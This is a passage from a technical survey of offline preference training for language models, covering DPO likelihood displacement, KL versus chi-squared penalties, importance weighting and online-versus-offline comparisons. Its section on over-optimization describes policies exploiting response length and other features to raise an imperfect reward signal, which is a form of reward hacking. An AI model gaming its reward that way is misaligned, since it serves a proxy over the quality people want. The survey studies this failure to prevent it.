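The size of the fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's 96-point fall was benign because its output was still yes in a different spelling, while a 21-point fall in Gemma moved some probability to the opposite answer. Earlier explanations for this displacement were limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between many training examples, but none of these can explain it on one prompt with one-token answers. IPO produced similar results.

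For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over all tokens of the preferred response to get a vector p, and do the same for the rejected response to get r. Their similarity measure, the CHES score, is

CHES = p · r − p · p.

If r is at right angles to p, the score is −p · p, which is low. If r points the same way and is 1.5 times as long, the score is +0.5 × p · p. A high score predicts that lowering the probability of the rejected response will also lower that of the preferred one. Because hidden states mostly point in similar directions, a rejected response with more tokens than the preferred one also tends to raise the score.

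They tested the measure by training on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so a simple search for near-duplicate text would miss many of the harmful pairs.

#### Training a model to refuse

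In the most serious result, DPO training meant to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The preference data ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

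Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with No over Never, such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another and gives no example of a harmful answer to avoid. The failure occurred even though the responses came from the starting model itself, so data that look ideal by other measures can still cause it.

These experiments used small models and a narrow dataset, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following. Later work has confirmed that displacement occurs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes this tendency to pairs of responses with similar meanings.

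### Over-optimization without a reward model

A policy can get better at first because of the same drift that later makes it worse. In RLHF, over-optimization means that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one reward model, the "gold standard", stand in for people. It labelled the data for a second reward model, and the policy optimized the second. For RL, the gold score followed the curve

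gain = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL(policy || reference),

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It is back to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether too much optimization would still make the policy worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. At values of β that let the policy move far from the reference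 model, most runs with the largest model peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The 1B model reached the highest KL values and began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO drifted less than the other two losses, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or no over-optimization. This is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that a squared loss stayed stable where DPO's logistic loss collapsed. The RLHF curve also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the fit doesn't justify using the exact formula to predict when a new run will peak.

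The policies exploited response length. The implicit reward followed length most closely in the smallest models and in runs with a tight limit on KL. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity to change relies on the simplest feature that separates the pairs. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimization, so the policies must have exploited other features too.

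#### When falling probabilities are harmless

In the same experiments, the win rate at first rose while the preferred responses became less likely. This is expected if supervised fine-tuning has already trained the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, because they are then roughly samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio is about −KL(reference || policy), the negative forward KL, which can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Even the ideal RLHF policy for responses A, B and C lowers the average log-probability of the reference's samples by 0.19.

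Past a certain point, the win rate fell as the preferred responses kept losing probability. So no fixed drop in log-probability separates harmless from harmful displacement, and the trainer has to check what the policy now writes. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on one preference between two paths through a tree of choices. Both paths lost probability, and paths outside the data gained a substantial share. Training can therefore reach the outcome in the earlier calculation, where a policy with a perfect loss favours an unseen response.

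### Remedies and their costs

#### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest remedy is a larger β. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1. Reaching that margin multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5. However, a larger β holds back good changes as much as bad ones, and it still sets no limit on the margin for pairs labeled only once.

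Early stopping requires no extra training, but it does require judging outputs from each checkpoint. If quality can peak a quarter of the way through a pass over the data, saving checkpoints only at the end of each pass is too late. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, so the trainer should judge the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

#### Removing similar pairs

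Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal data with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data with the starting model, but the filter discarded at least 85% of the pairs. That may be acceptable for refusals, where the policy learned nothing useful from most pairs. It could do more harm in mathematics, where the policy may need to learn from pairs of solutions that differ only by a wrong sign.

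#### Adding a likelihood term

Another option is to add α times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. The combined push on its log-probability is then

β × σ(−margin) + α.

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the added likelihood term is 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the start and more than 500 times as strong at a margin of 4. Training then becomes imitation of the preferred responses, which helps only if those responses are better than the model's own. In their two-response example, the loss still behaved like DPO's at α = 0.1 but pulled the policy far from the reference at α = 10. In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

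#### Penalizing only a fall

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference. Its loss is

−log σ( margin − λ × max( 0, −implicit reward of preferred response ) ).

In the example with implicit rewards of −2 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one, setting λ = 5 in DPO-Positive turns the margin of 4 into 4 − 10 = −6 and raises the loss from 0.018 to 6.0. Training then pushes the preferred response up six times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. Cho and colleagues object that a policy can still offset the penalty by lowering the rejected response further. Here, lowering its implicit reward to −16 would bring the loss back to 0.018. In a toy task, they found that DPO-Positive, like DPO, could still move probability to responses outside the data. DPO-Positive is abbreviated DPOP, but *Boosting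 Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different penalty, on the response that the reference model produces by always choosing its most likely token.

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's:

λ × policy probability + (1 − λ) × reference probability.

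In Bounded-DPO, the mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability soon does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the preferred response provably keeps at least (1 − λ) of its reference probability, which is half when λ = 0.5. However, the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response, so Bounded-DPO prevents displacement but still lets the policy memorize its data.

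*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.8, a pair in which both implicit rewards fall to −2 has a margin of −0.4 instead of 0, so the loss increases when both rewards fall by the same amount. However, the margin no longer estimates how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

Fixes that work in short runs may fail in longer ones. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that several of them became unstable with about 100,000 examples and up to five passes through the data. The paper proposes changing the update instead of the loss. Its method takes the step that would make the preferred responses more likely and removes any part that would also make the rejected ones more likely. When the responses are very similar, little of the step remains, so the policy learns little from them, but they also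 do it little harm.

### Why a KL penalty is weak pessimism

The KL penalty is supposed to act like the pessimism in offline RL, growing as the evidence gets weaker. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it grows too slowly. If a policy switches entirely to one response with reference probability p, its KL divergence is log(1/p). That is 4.6 when p is 1%, and 14.6 when p is 0.000045%. The second response is 22,000 times rarer, and an ordinary dataset would contain no example of it, but the penalty is only about three times as large.

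They prove that the error of a learned reward on the policy's own responses grows with the square root of a different quantity,

C(policy) = average, over the policy's responses, of ( policy probability / reference probability ).

C is an average version of the coverage coefficient. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so a penalty on the divergence rises with the possible error. The divergence is 49.5 for the first response above and 1.1 million for the second.

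Suppose the learned reward wrongly ranks the rarer response 1 above all others, with β = 0.1. Moving 1% of the probability to it raises the estimated average reward by 0.01 and adds a KL penalty of 0.009, so the move improves the KL objective. The chi-squared penalty for the same move would be about 11.

#### The chi-squared loss

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. If z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, DPO uses β × log z as the implicit reward, and χPO uses β × (z + log z). The loss is

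−log σ( clip[ β × (z + log z) for preferred − β × (z + log z) for rejected ] ),

where the clip keeps the difference within twice the largest possible reward on either side. The extra z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps the KL penalty alongside it. In the example, the ideal policy under the combined penalty would make the overrated response about 9 times as likely, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

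With n preference pairs, and with high probability, χPO's shortfall from any chosen policy π is at most

a constant × V × e^(2R) × √( C(π) × log(number of candidate policies) / n ).

R is the largest reward, and V is the largest difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt. Only the coverage of π appears in this guarantee, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might return.

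An example with four responses shows the difference. Suppose the reference policy produces a response worth 0.5 half the time and a bad response worth 0 49% of the time. It produces each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and one of them is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. The learner knows these values but not which rare response is worth 1. In 13% of datasets with 100 pairs, neither rare response appears, so the learner has to guess and may be wrong.

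| Policy after a wrong guess | First response | Overrated response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, DPO also makes every response in the data less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. A well-chosen β recovers most of the loss in this small case, but Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's disadvantage grows with the amount of data for any β. Adding a likelihood term to DPO does not solve the problem either.

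The guarantee depends on three demanding assumptions: the reference generated the pairs, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the candidate policies include the ideal one. The best β depends on the coverage of π, which is unknown. With R = 5, the factor e^(2R) alone is about 22,000.

The new term also matters only when some response has become more likely. If both stored responses have become far less likely, z is close to zero for each, and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. In theory, the bound on V excludes a policy that moves most of its probability to an unseen response, but the clip acts only on stored pairs, so the trainer still needs to sample from the policy.

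### A policy held too close to poor data

The opposite failure is a policy that hardly improves on the data. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, faced this concern when training Llama 2 70B to answer hotel reviews. The preferred responses in their data were real replies by hotel managers, and some of these replies were poor. They argue that the KL penalty is too conservative for such data because it makes the policy match both which replies the reference can give and how often it gives each one.

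How much this matters depends on β. If the reference gives an excellent kind of reply 1% of the time, with a reward 1 higher than its usual reply, the ideal policy gives it 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The argument is also about the ideal policy, and an actual DPO run may drift much further.

Wang and Ge want the policy to choose freely among replies that people plausibly write, much as BEAR does for robot actions. They train a separate model to estimate how probable each reply is in the human data, and add λ times the average log of that estimate over the policy's samples. But this term favours common replies. With λ = 1, a reply with an estimated probability of 0.5 scores −0.7 and one with 0.01 scores −4.6, although the data support both. In their performance bound, the performance lost by staying near the data grows with β + λ, so the new term looks more like a second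 constraint than a relaxation of the first.

Human judges preferred the full method's replies overall, with a 71.8% win rate. That method also added missing facts to the training prompts, built preference pairs from theories of customer service and ordered them from easy to hard. The win rate therefore doesn't show how much the change in conservatism contributed.

Huang and colleagues find the KL penalty too weak, and Wang and Ge find it too strong, but both can be right about the same run. Suppose a reply with a reference probability of 1% really is better by 1, and an untested reply with a probability of 0.000045% only seems better by 4. Under the KL penalty, switching entirely to the good reply improves the objective if β is below 0.22, and switching entirely to the untested one improves it if β is below 0.27. Any β low enough to allow the improvement therefore also allows the mistake.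 Under a chi-squared penalty, the limits are 0.02 and 0.0000036, so any β between them allows only the improvement.

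## Reweighting samples drawn from an older policy

Importance weighting changes how much each stored sample counts, so that old samples can be used in place of new ones. It lets the policy move away from its data, whereas a KL or chi-squared penalty keeps the policy close to it.

Suppose a trainer wants the average of some quantity f, such as the reward, over the current policy's responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by the behaviour probability gives

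sum of policy probability × f = sum of behaviour probability × ( policy probability / behaviour probability ) × f.

The left side averages f over the policy's own samples. The right side averages over stored samples, with each f multiplied by its importance weight, the ratio in brackets.

When a file contains equal shares of A, B and C and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weights are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. Without the weights, training on this file moved the three logits by +0.33, 0 and −0.33 on average. With them, the average step is +0.30, −0.16 and −0.14, which is exactly the on-policy step.

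Reweighting requires the trainer to know the behaviour policy's probabilities, and the behaviour policy must be able to produce every response the current policy can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that language models meet the second condition because a softmax gives every response a probability above zero. But the condition fails when sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens, as they do for many generators.

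Reweighting cannot account for responses missing from the dataset. Suppose the behaviour policy produces A and B half the time each and never C, while the policy being trained gives C a probability of 10%. The weighted average reward is 0.5, but the trained policy's true average is 0.4. The problem is detectable because the weights should average 1 but average 0.9, leaving out the 10% probability of C.

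### Why the weights break down on long text

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each token is 1% more likely under the current policy, the weight of a 1,000-token response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. In a batch with one response of each kind, the first would count almost 500 million times as much as the second.

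The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = ( sum of weights )² / sum of squared weights.

Five samples with equal weights have an effective sample size of 5. If the weights are 9, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, the effective sample size is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is 100 / 81.25, or about 1.23. The five samples are then worth little more than one.

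Token ratios that average out can cause the same problem. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token is about 10% more or less likely than under the older policy. In a large dataset of 100-token responses, the effective sample size is then about 37% of the number of responses. With 1,000-token responses, it is about 1/22,000 of that number.

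The effective sample size can be high even when the data are inadequate. Take again the output that the behaviour policy produces 0.2% of the time and the current policy half the time. If it appears twice in 1,000 samples, each copy has a weight of 250, and the effective sample size is 8. If it never appears, all the weights are about 0.5 and the effective sample size is 1,000. The trainer should therefore also check that the weights average about 1.

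### Estimating a policy's reward from logs

The simplest form of off-policy evaluation averages weight × reward over the logged responses. Suppose that in the group of five, the response with a weight of 9 earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0. The estimate is 9 / 5 = 1.8, although no reward exceeds 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives 9 / 10 = 0.9. This version adds a small bias but always stays within the range of the recorded rewards. Both estimates depend almost entirely on one response.

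A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts rewards:

average predicted reward over the policy's responses + average over the log of [ weight × ( actual reward − predicted reward ) ].

Suppose the model predicts 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5 for A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The predictions alone give the policy an average reward of 0.43. With the equal-shares file, the second term is −0.03, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.40. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right, so it is called "doubly robust". It also varies less when the predictions are good, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. If the file lacks C, nothing corrects the prediction for C, and the estimate is 0.45.

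For tasks with many steps, fitted Q evaluation avoids weights, so it needs neither behaviour probabilities nor a long product of ratios. The trainer fixes the policy and learns its Q-function through repeated backups. Each target uses an action drawn from that policy, not the action with the highest estimate. Averaging the learned Q-function over starting states, with actions drawn from the policy, gives an estimate of the policy's value. However, if the policy takes actions that the log lacks, extrapolation error directly affects the estimate.

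Few language model developers need off-policy evaluation, because they can usually run the model on test prompts and score its answers, even if they trained it entirely offline. It matters more when a trial could do harm or is expensive, as in medicine or with an agent that can change real accounts.

#### Reusing human labels

New human judgements are harder to obtain than new samples, so Ackermann and colleagues keep sampling from the policy but reuse the stored comparisons to retrain the reward model. They weight each pair by the product of its two responses' importance ratios, so that the reward model fits best on the kinds of responses the current policy produces.

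Reweighting helps because a reward model that cannot represent people's judgements exactly will be wrong about some responses. Without weights, it is most accurate on the starting model's responses, however many labels it gets. A reward model that could fit the judgements perfectly would not need the weights, given enough data.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model only at intervals, because retraining it after every policy update would take too much compute. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, their method did better than DPO and ordinary RLHF with PPO. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the correction becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples.

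### Limiting the weights

A trainer can accept some bias in return for steadier estimates. Ackermann and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other divides the policy's probability by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities instead of the behaviour probability alone. A third is to truncate the weights at a maximum. The table applies each method to the five weights from earlier, using the square root, a half-and-half mixture and a maximum of 1.

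| Method | First weight | Other four | First response's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 9 | 0.25 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Square root | 3 | 0.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Mixture | 1.8 | 0.4 | 53% | 3.0 |
| Truncation at 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 3.2 |
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 20% | 5.0 |

All of these methods give too little weight to responses that the current policy has come to favour.

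PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token. A token that has become 1% more likely gets a weight of 1.01, even if it belongs to a response whose full weight would be 21,000. This corrects for the older policy's choice of that token but not for its choice of the tokens before it. The resulting bias is small after a few updates and grows as the policies diverge.

Both algorithms also clip the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. On a fixed dataset, most tokens eventually cross these limits, so training stalls.

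Clipping does not reliably keep the policy close to the old one either. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, note that every ratio equals 1 at the first update, so clipping does not limit that step. If the step moves the policy too far, clipping only removes the gradient that would move it further and cannot bring it back.

Nominally online training also needs such corrections. Large systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights. If generation and training run at the same time, the generator may also be several updates behind. Developers therefore add a second ratio, between the probabilities the two programs assign, and some delete tokens or whole responses with extreme ratios.

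### Treating good and bad samples differently

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proposes TOPR, a version of the basic policy-gradient rule, REINFORCE, that weights good and bad responses differently. A response with a reward of zero or more gets a weight of 1, while a response with a negative reward gets its importance weight, truncated at 1.

The difference comes from how each method treats rare responses. Plain REINFORCE keeps lowering the probability of a stored bad response long after the policy has stopped producing it, as happened in Anand and colleagues' code models, which collapsed. TOPR shrinks the response's importance weight as the response becomes less likely, which has the same effect as no longer sampling it. The same weighting would make good responses that the policy seldom produces very slow to learn, so TOPR keeps their weight at 1.

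| Method | Weight on a good response | Weight on a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 1 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE on stored data | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weighting | Ratio | Ratio |
| Truncated importance weighting | Ratio, at most 1 | Ratio, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | Ratio, at most 1 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has an upper limit. If the weight on bad responses had any minimum above zero, training could raise the objective without limit by making those responses less and less likely.

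The TOPR experiments trained Llama 3 8B on 16 of its own solutions to each GSM8K training question. Correct solutions received a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, and training made one pass through the data without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, while PPO made little progress. DPO had good results but ended well below TOPR. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy.

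Full importance weights did as well as TOPR in the standard setup, but only because a limit on the size of each update hid their instability. When that limit was loosened and 60% of the training solutions were incorrect, the model trained with full weights used faulty reasoning in 31% of its solutions, compared with 12% for the starting model. TOPR still improved on the starting model.

The baseline controlled the balance between correct and incorrect solutions. With rewards of 1 and −1, subtracting a baseline c changes their sizes to 1 − c and 1 + c. If half the solutions are correct, c = 0.8 makes the correct ones count for 10% of the total. Accuracy was highest when correct solutions counted for 10% to 20%, whatever their actual share. This may be partly because incorrect solutions soon lose their influence. If each token of a 500-token solution has become 1% less likely, its weight is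 0.007.

#### A fixed store of old training runs

The solutions in that experiment came from the starting model, so the data began on-policy. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more varied dataset. They used GRPO to train three specialist models from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. They saved about 800,000 responses from these runs, along with the probability the specialist gave each response when generating it. Then they trained a fresh copy of the starting model on 140,000 of the responses, half successes and half failures, without generating any new ones.

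Their loss is close to TOPR's but replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which they rescale for each prompt to make the three subjects comparable. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7 |
| DPO | 62.6 |
| Off-policy GRPO with clipping | 63.7 |
| TOPR | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning on successes only | 67.2 |
| REGEN | 68.2 |
| Fresh samples, with the specialists as teachers | 68.8 |

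REGEN performed nearly as well as training on fresh samples and processed about five times as many tokens per second. However, fine-tuning on successes alone came within a point of REGEN, so the weighted failures added little. The dataset was also unusually good because online RL had already done the exploration. It recorded three policies as they improved from the same starting model. A dataset from one unchanging policy would cover much less.

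### Weighting preference pairs

Preference datasets seldom include behaviour probabilities. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, leave them out. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight for each response:

weight = exp( log probability under the current policy / number of tokens ).

Each response's weight is one divided by its perplexity, and the pair's weight is the product of the two. If both responses have a perplexity of 2, the pair's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both have a perplexity of 8, it is about 0.016, so the pair counts one-sixteenth as much. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length keeps the weights usable on long text.

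Some prompts make the model less certain, which would lower the weights of even its own responses. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, that average is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the adjusted values are 1.18 and 0.29.

WPO weights each response using only the numerator of the importance ratio, so it does not turn old data into on-policy data. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weight would be correct only if the behaviour policy had produced all responses with equal probability. Otherwise, a response that both policies favour counts too much, because it is already common in the data and also gets a high weight.

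WPO still outperformed DPO in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 experiments. With UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, Mistral 7B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 24.4 with WPO and 20.6 with DPO, and Llama 3 8B scored 33.8 with WPO and 28.2 with DPO, averaged over five runs. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the preferred one usually did worse than plain DPO. This fits the idea that a policy gains most from learning to avoid mistakes it would make. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap to on-policy training.

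A later test in text-to-speech found no such benefit. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech generator to prefer real recordings to its own output. A speech recognizer's word error rate was 3.87% on the untrained model's output, 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. With a β ten times smaller, the rates were 29.78% for DPO and 25.57% for WPO. WPO can reduce the influence of an unlikely pair, but it still pushes the policy in the same direction as DPO. If most pairs are about equally unlikely, the weights mainly rescale the loss.

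### Regressing on the optimum instead

DRO and QRPO avoid ratios between old and new policies. They rely on the fact that, under the optimal policy, a response's reward minus its implicit reward equals β × log Z. This holds regardless of where the response came from, so both losses work on old and new samples.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call this property generation consistency. Their algorithm, AGRO, trains the policy towards it using data from any source. They also show that applying the usual KL-regularized policy gradient unchanged to off-policy data does not lead to the optimal policy.

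This property makes importance weights unnecessary, but coverage still matters, as the C-heavy policy's perfect DRO loss showed. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the source of the data still determines which responses appear and how often. If the model cannot fit every target, it will fit the common ones best.

#### How OAPL works

Ritter and colleagues designed OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy) for generators that run many updates behind. The generator serves as the reference policy, and nothing ties the policy to the original model. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of responses, and the trainer estimates β × log Z as

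V = β × log( average of exp( reward / β ) over the group ).

The loss on each response has the same form as DRO's:

( β × log( policy probability / generator probability ) − ( reward − V ) )².

Suppose one of four responses is correct and has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 1. Then V is 0.36, so the correct response should become 1.9 times as likely and the others 0.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, V is 0.86, and the factors are 4.0 and about 0.0002. The ratio of the policy's probability to the generator's appears only inside a logarithm, which reduces a factor of 21,000 to about 10.

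In practice, Ritter and colleagues use one β to compute V and a much smaller one in the loss. For mathematics, they tried 1 and 5 for V, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. With values of 1 and 0.01, the correct response in the example should become e⁶⁴ times as likely, which is impossible when it already makes up a quarter of the group. The theory therefore describes the version with a single β, while the targets in the experiments mostly determine whether a response should become more or less likely, not by how much.

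#### What the reported lag means

In the mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with OAPL, refreshing the generator every 50 updates, and compared it with GRPO, which used importance weights and data at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems and kept its outputs more varied. It also stayed stable when they refreshed the generator every 100 updates. The accuracy figures are each run's best during training, averaged over three runs, which makes both methods look better.

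The figure of more than 400 updates comes from the coding experiment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote eight programs for each training problem, and Ritter and colleagues dropped the problems it never solved. They then trained the model on the remaining problems for about 400 updates without sampling new programs from the updated model. After that, the trained model wrote new programs for 4,000 problems, and they trained it on those programs for four more passes.

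On LiveCodeBench, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting point. The final model used about 200,000 generated programs, while DeepCoder used about 650,000. The comparison is uncertain because Ritter and colleagues picked the best of four checkpoints on the benchmark itself and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%.

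This experiment shows that a policy can learn from samples hundreds of updates old, but not that a permanently fixed dataset is enough, because the partly trained model generated the second dataset. New mistakes from the first round could appear in that dataset and get a low score. OAPL is semi-online by the definitions used here. The data were also favourable because the model generated them itself, the generator's probabilities were available, and tests checked every program.

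Cheng and colleagues make a more direct comparison by applying one regression loss to several kinds of data. Their method, CBPO, keeps the original model as the reference, so it needs no behaviour probabilities and can reuse responses from any source. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks. Training on a fixed dataset of demonstrations and the starting model's responses gave the lowest accuracy, 38.3%. Training on only fresh responses from the current policy gave 41.8%. Adding older responses and those from the starting model raised this to 42.7%, and adding the demonstrations as well raised it to 44.6%.

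## Deciding whether offline training is enough

Online training does better when a program can check every answer, because each fresh sample brings a new and trustworthy score. Its advantage is harder to explain in preference training. Online RLHF and offline DPO can start from the same model and the same human labels, and RLHF's fresh samples add no new human judgements, yet RLHF usually produces the better policy. Whether a project can do without fresh samples depends on why this gap exists.

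### Five explanations tested on small models

Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons in 2024. They used four public datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chat Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. An 11-billion-parameter judge model, trained on the original labels, replaced human raters. It relabelled the pairs and later decided which policy's answers were better. The policies and the preference model that labelled the online samples each had 770 million parameters. Offline and online runs both used the IPO loss, but the offline runs trained on responses from the dataset and the online runs on responses from the current policy.

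The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because quality depends on how far a policy has moved from that model. In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets, especially for summaries and helpful dialogue. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since the researchers tried many settings for those runs and only one for the online runs.

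#### Coverage and quality of the data

An online run generates a wider range of responses than a dataset holds. To test whether this explains the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every response from an online run, with its labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on this data in its original order repeats the online run. When the order was random, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, even though it learned from the same responses and labels as the online run. Results were unharmed by light shuffling but became much worse with heavy shuffling. The design follows the tandem experiments on Atari, but IPO does no bootstrapping, so bootstrapping cannot be the cause here.

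Timing may be the reason. If the policy begins to make a certain mistake at step 3,000, the corrections in the online run start then too. After shuffling, many of them come before the policy starts making the mistake, and corrections of its early mistakes come after it has stopped making them. Chat Arena was an exception, since the shuffled data there brought the offline policy much closer to the online one.

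Training on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated new response pairs with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labelled the pairs with the 11B judge. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly and left it far below the policies that had generated the data. In theory, an IPO policy should improve on the policy that generated its data, but this assumes that the data policy can produce every possible response.

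Data close to the starting model worked better. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from step 800 of an online run gave better results than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. A bigger contrast between the two responses did not help by itself. The original dataset was also hard to improve on, and the starting model had already learned to imitate its responses.

#### Classification, loss and model size

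Offline policies wrote worse responses than online policies, even though they were better at ranking pairs of responses. They ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below about 50%. Offline training turns a policy into a classifier of pairs, and the policies classified less accurately than preference models, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. An online policy trains on responses that change as it changes, so it never has to become good at ranking any fixed set of pairs. A trainer who chose between the two approaches by accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore choose offline training, which produced the worse responses.

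Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, with Chat Arena again the exception. But with this loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The order of the samples therefore seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses. TOPR's results are consistent with this, since the stored bad responses were the ones that needed importance weights.

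The researchers also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, these larger policies learned much more from the shuffled data of what the online policy had learned. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank more slowly. All of these T5 models are old, and most are small, so we can't tell from these results how much the order of samples matters for a current model. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues still found a large gap between offline and online training with an 8B Llama model.

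### Why a detour through a reward model might help

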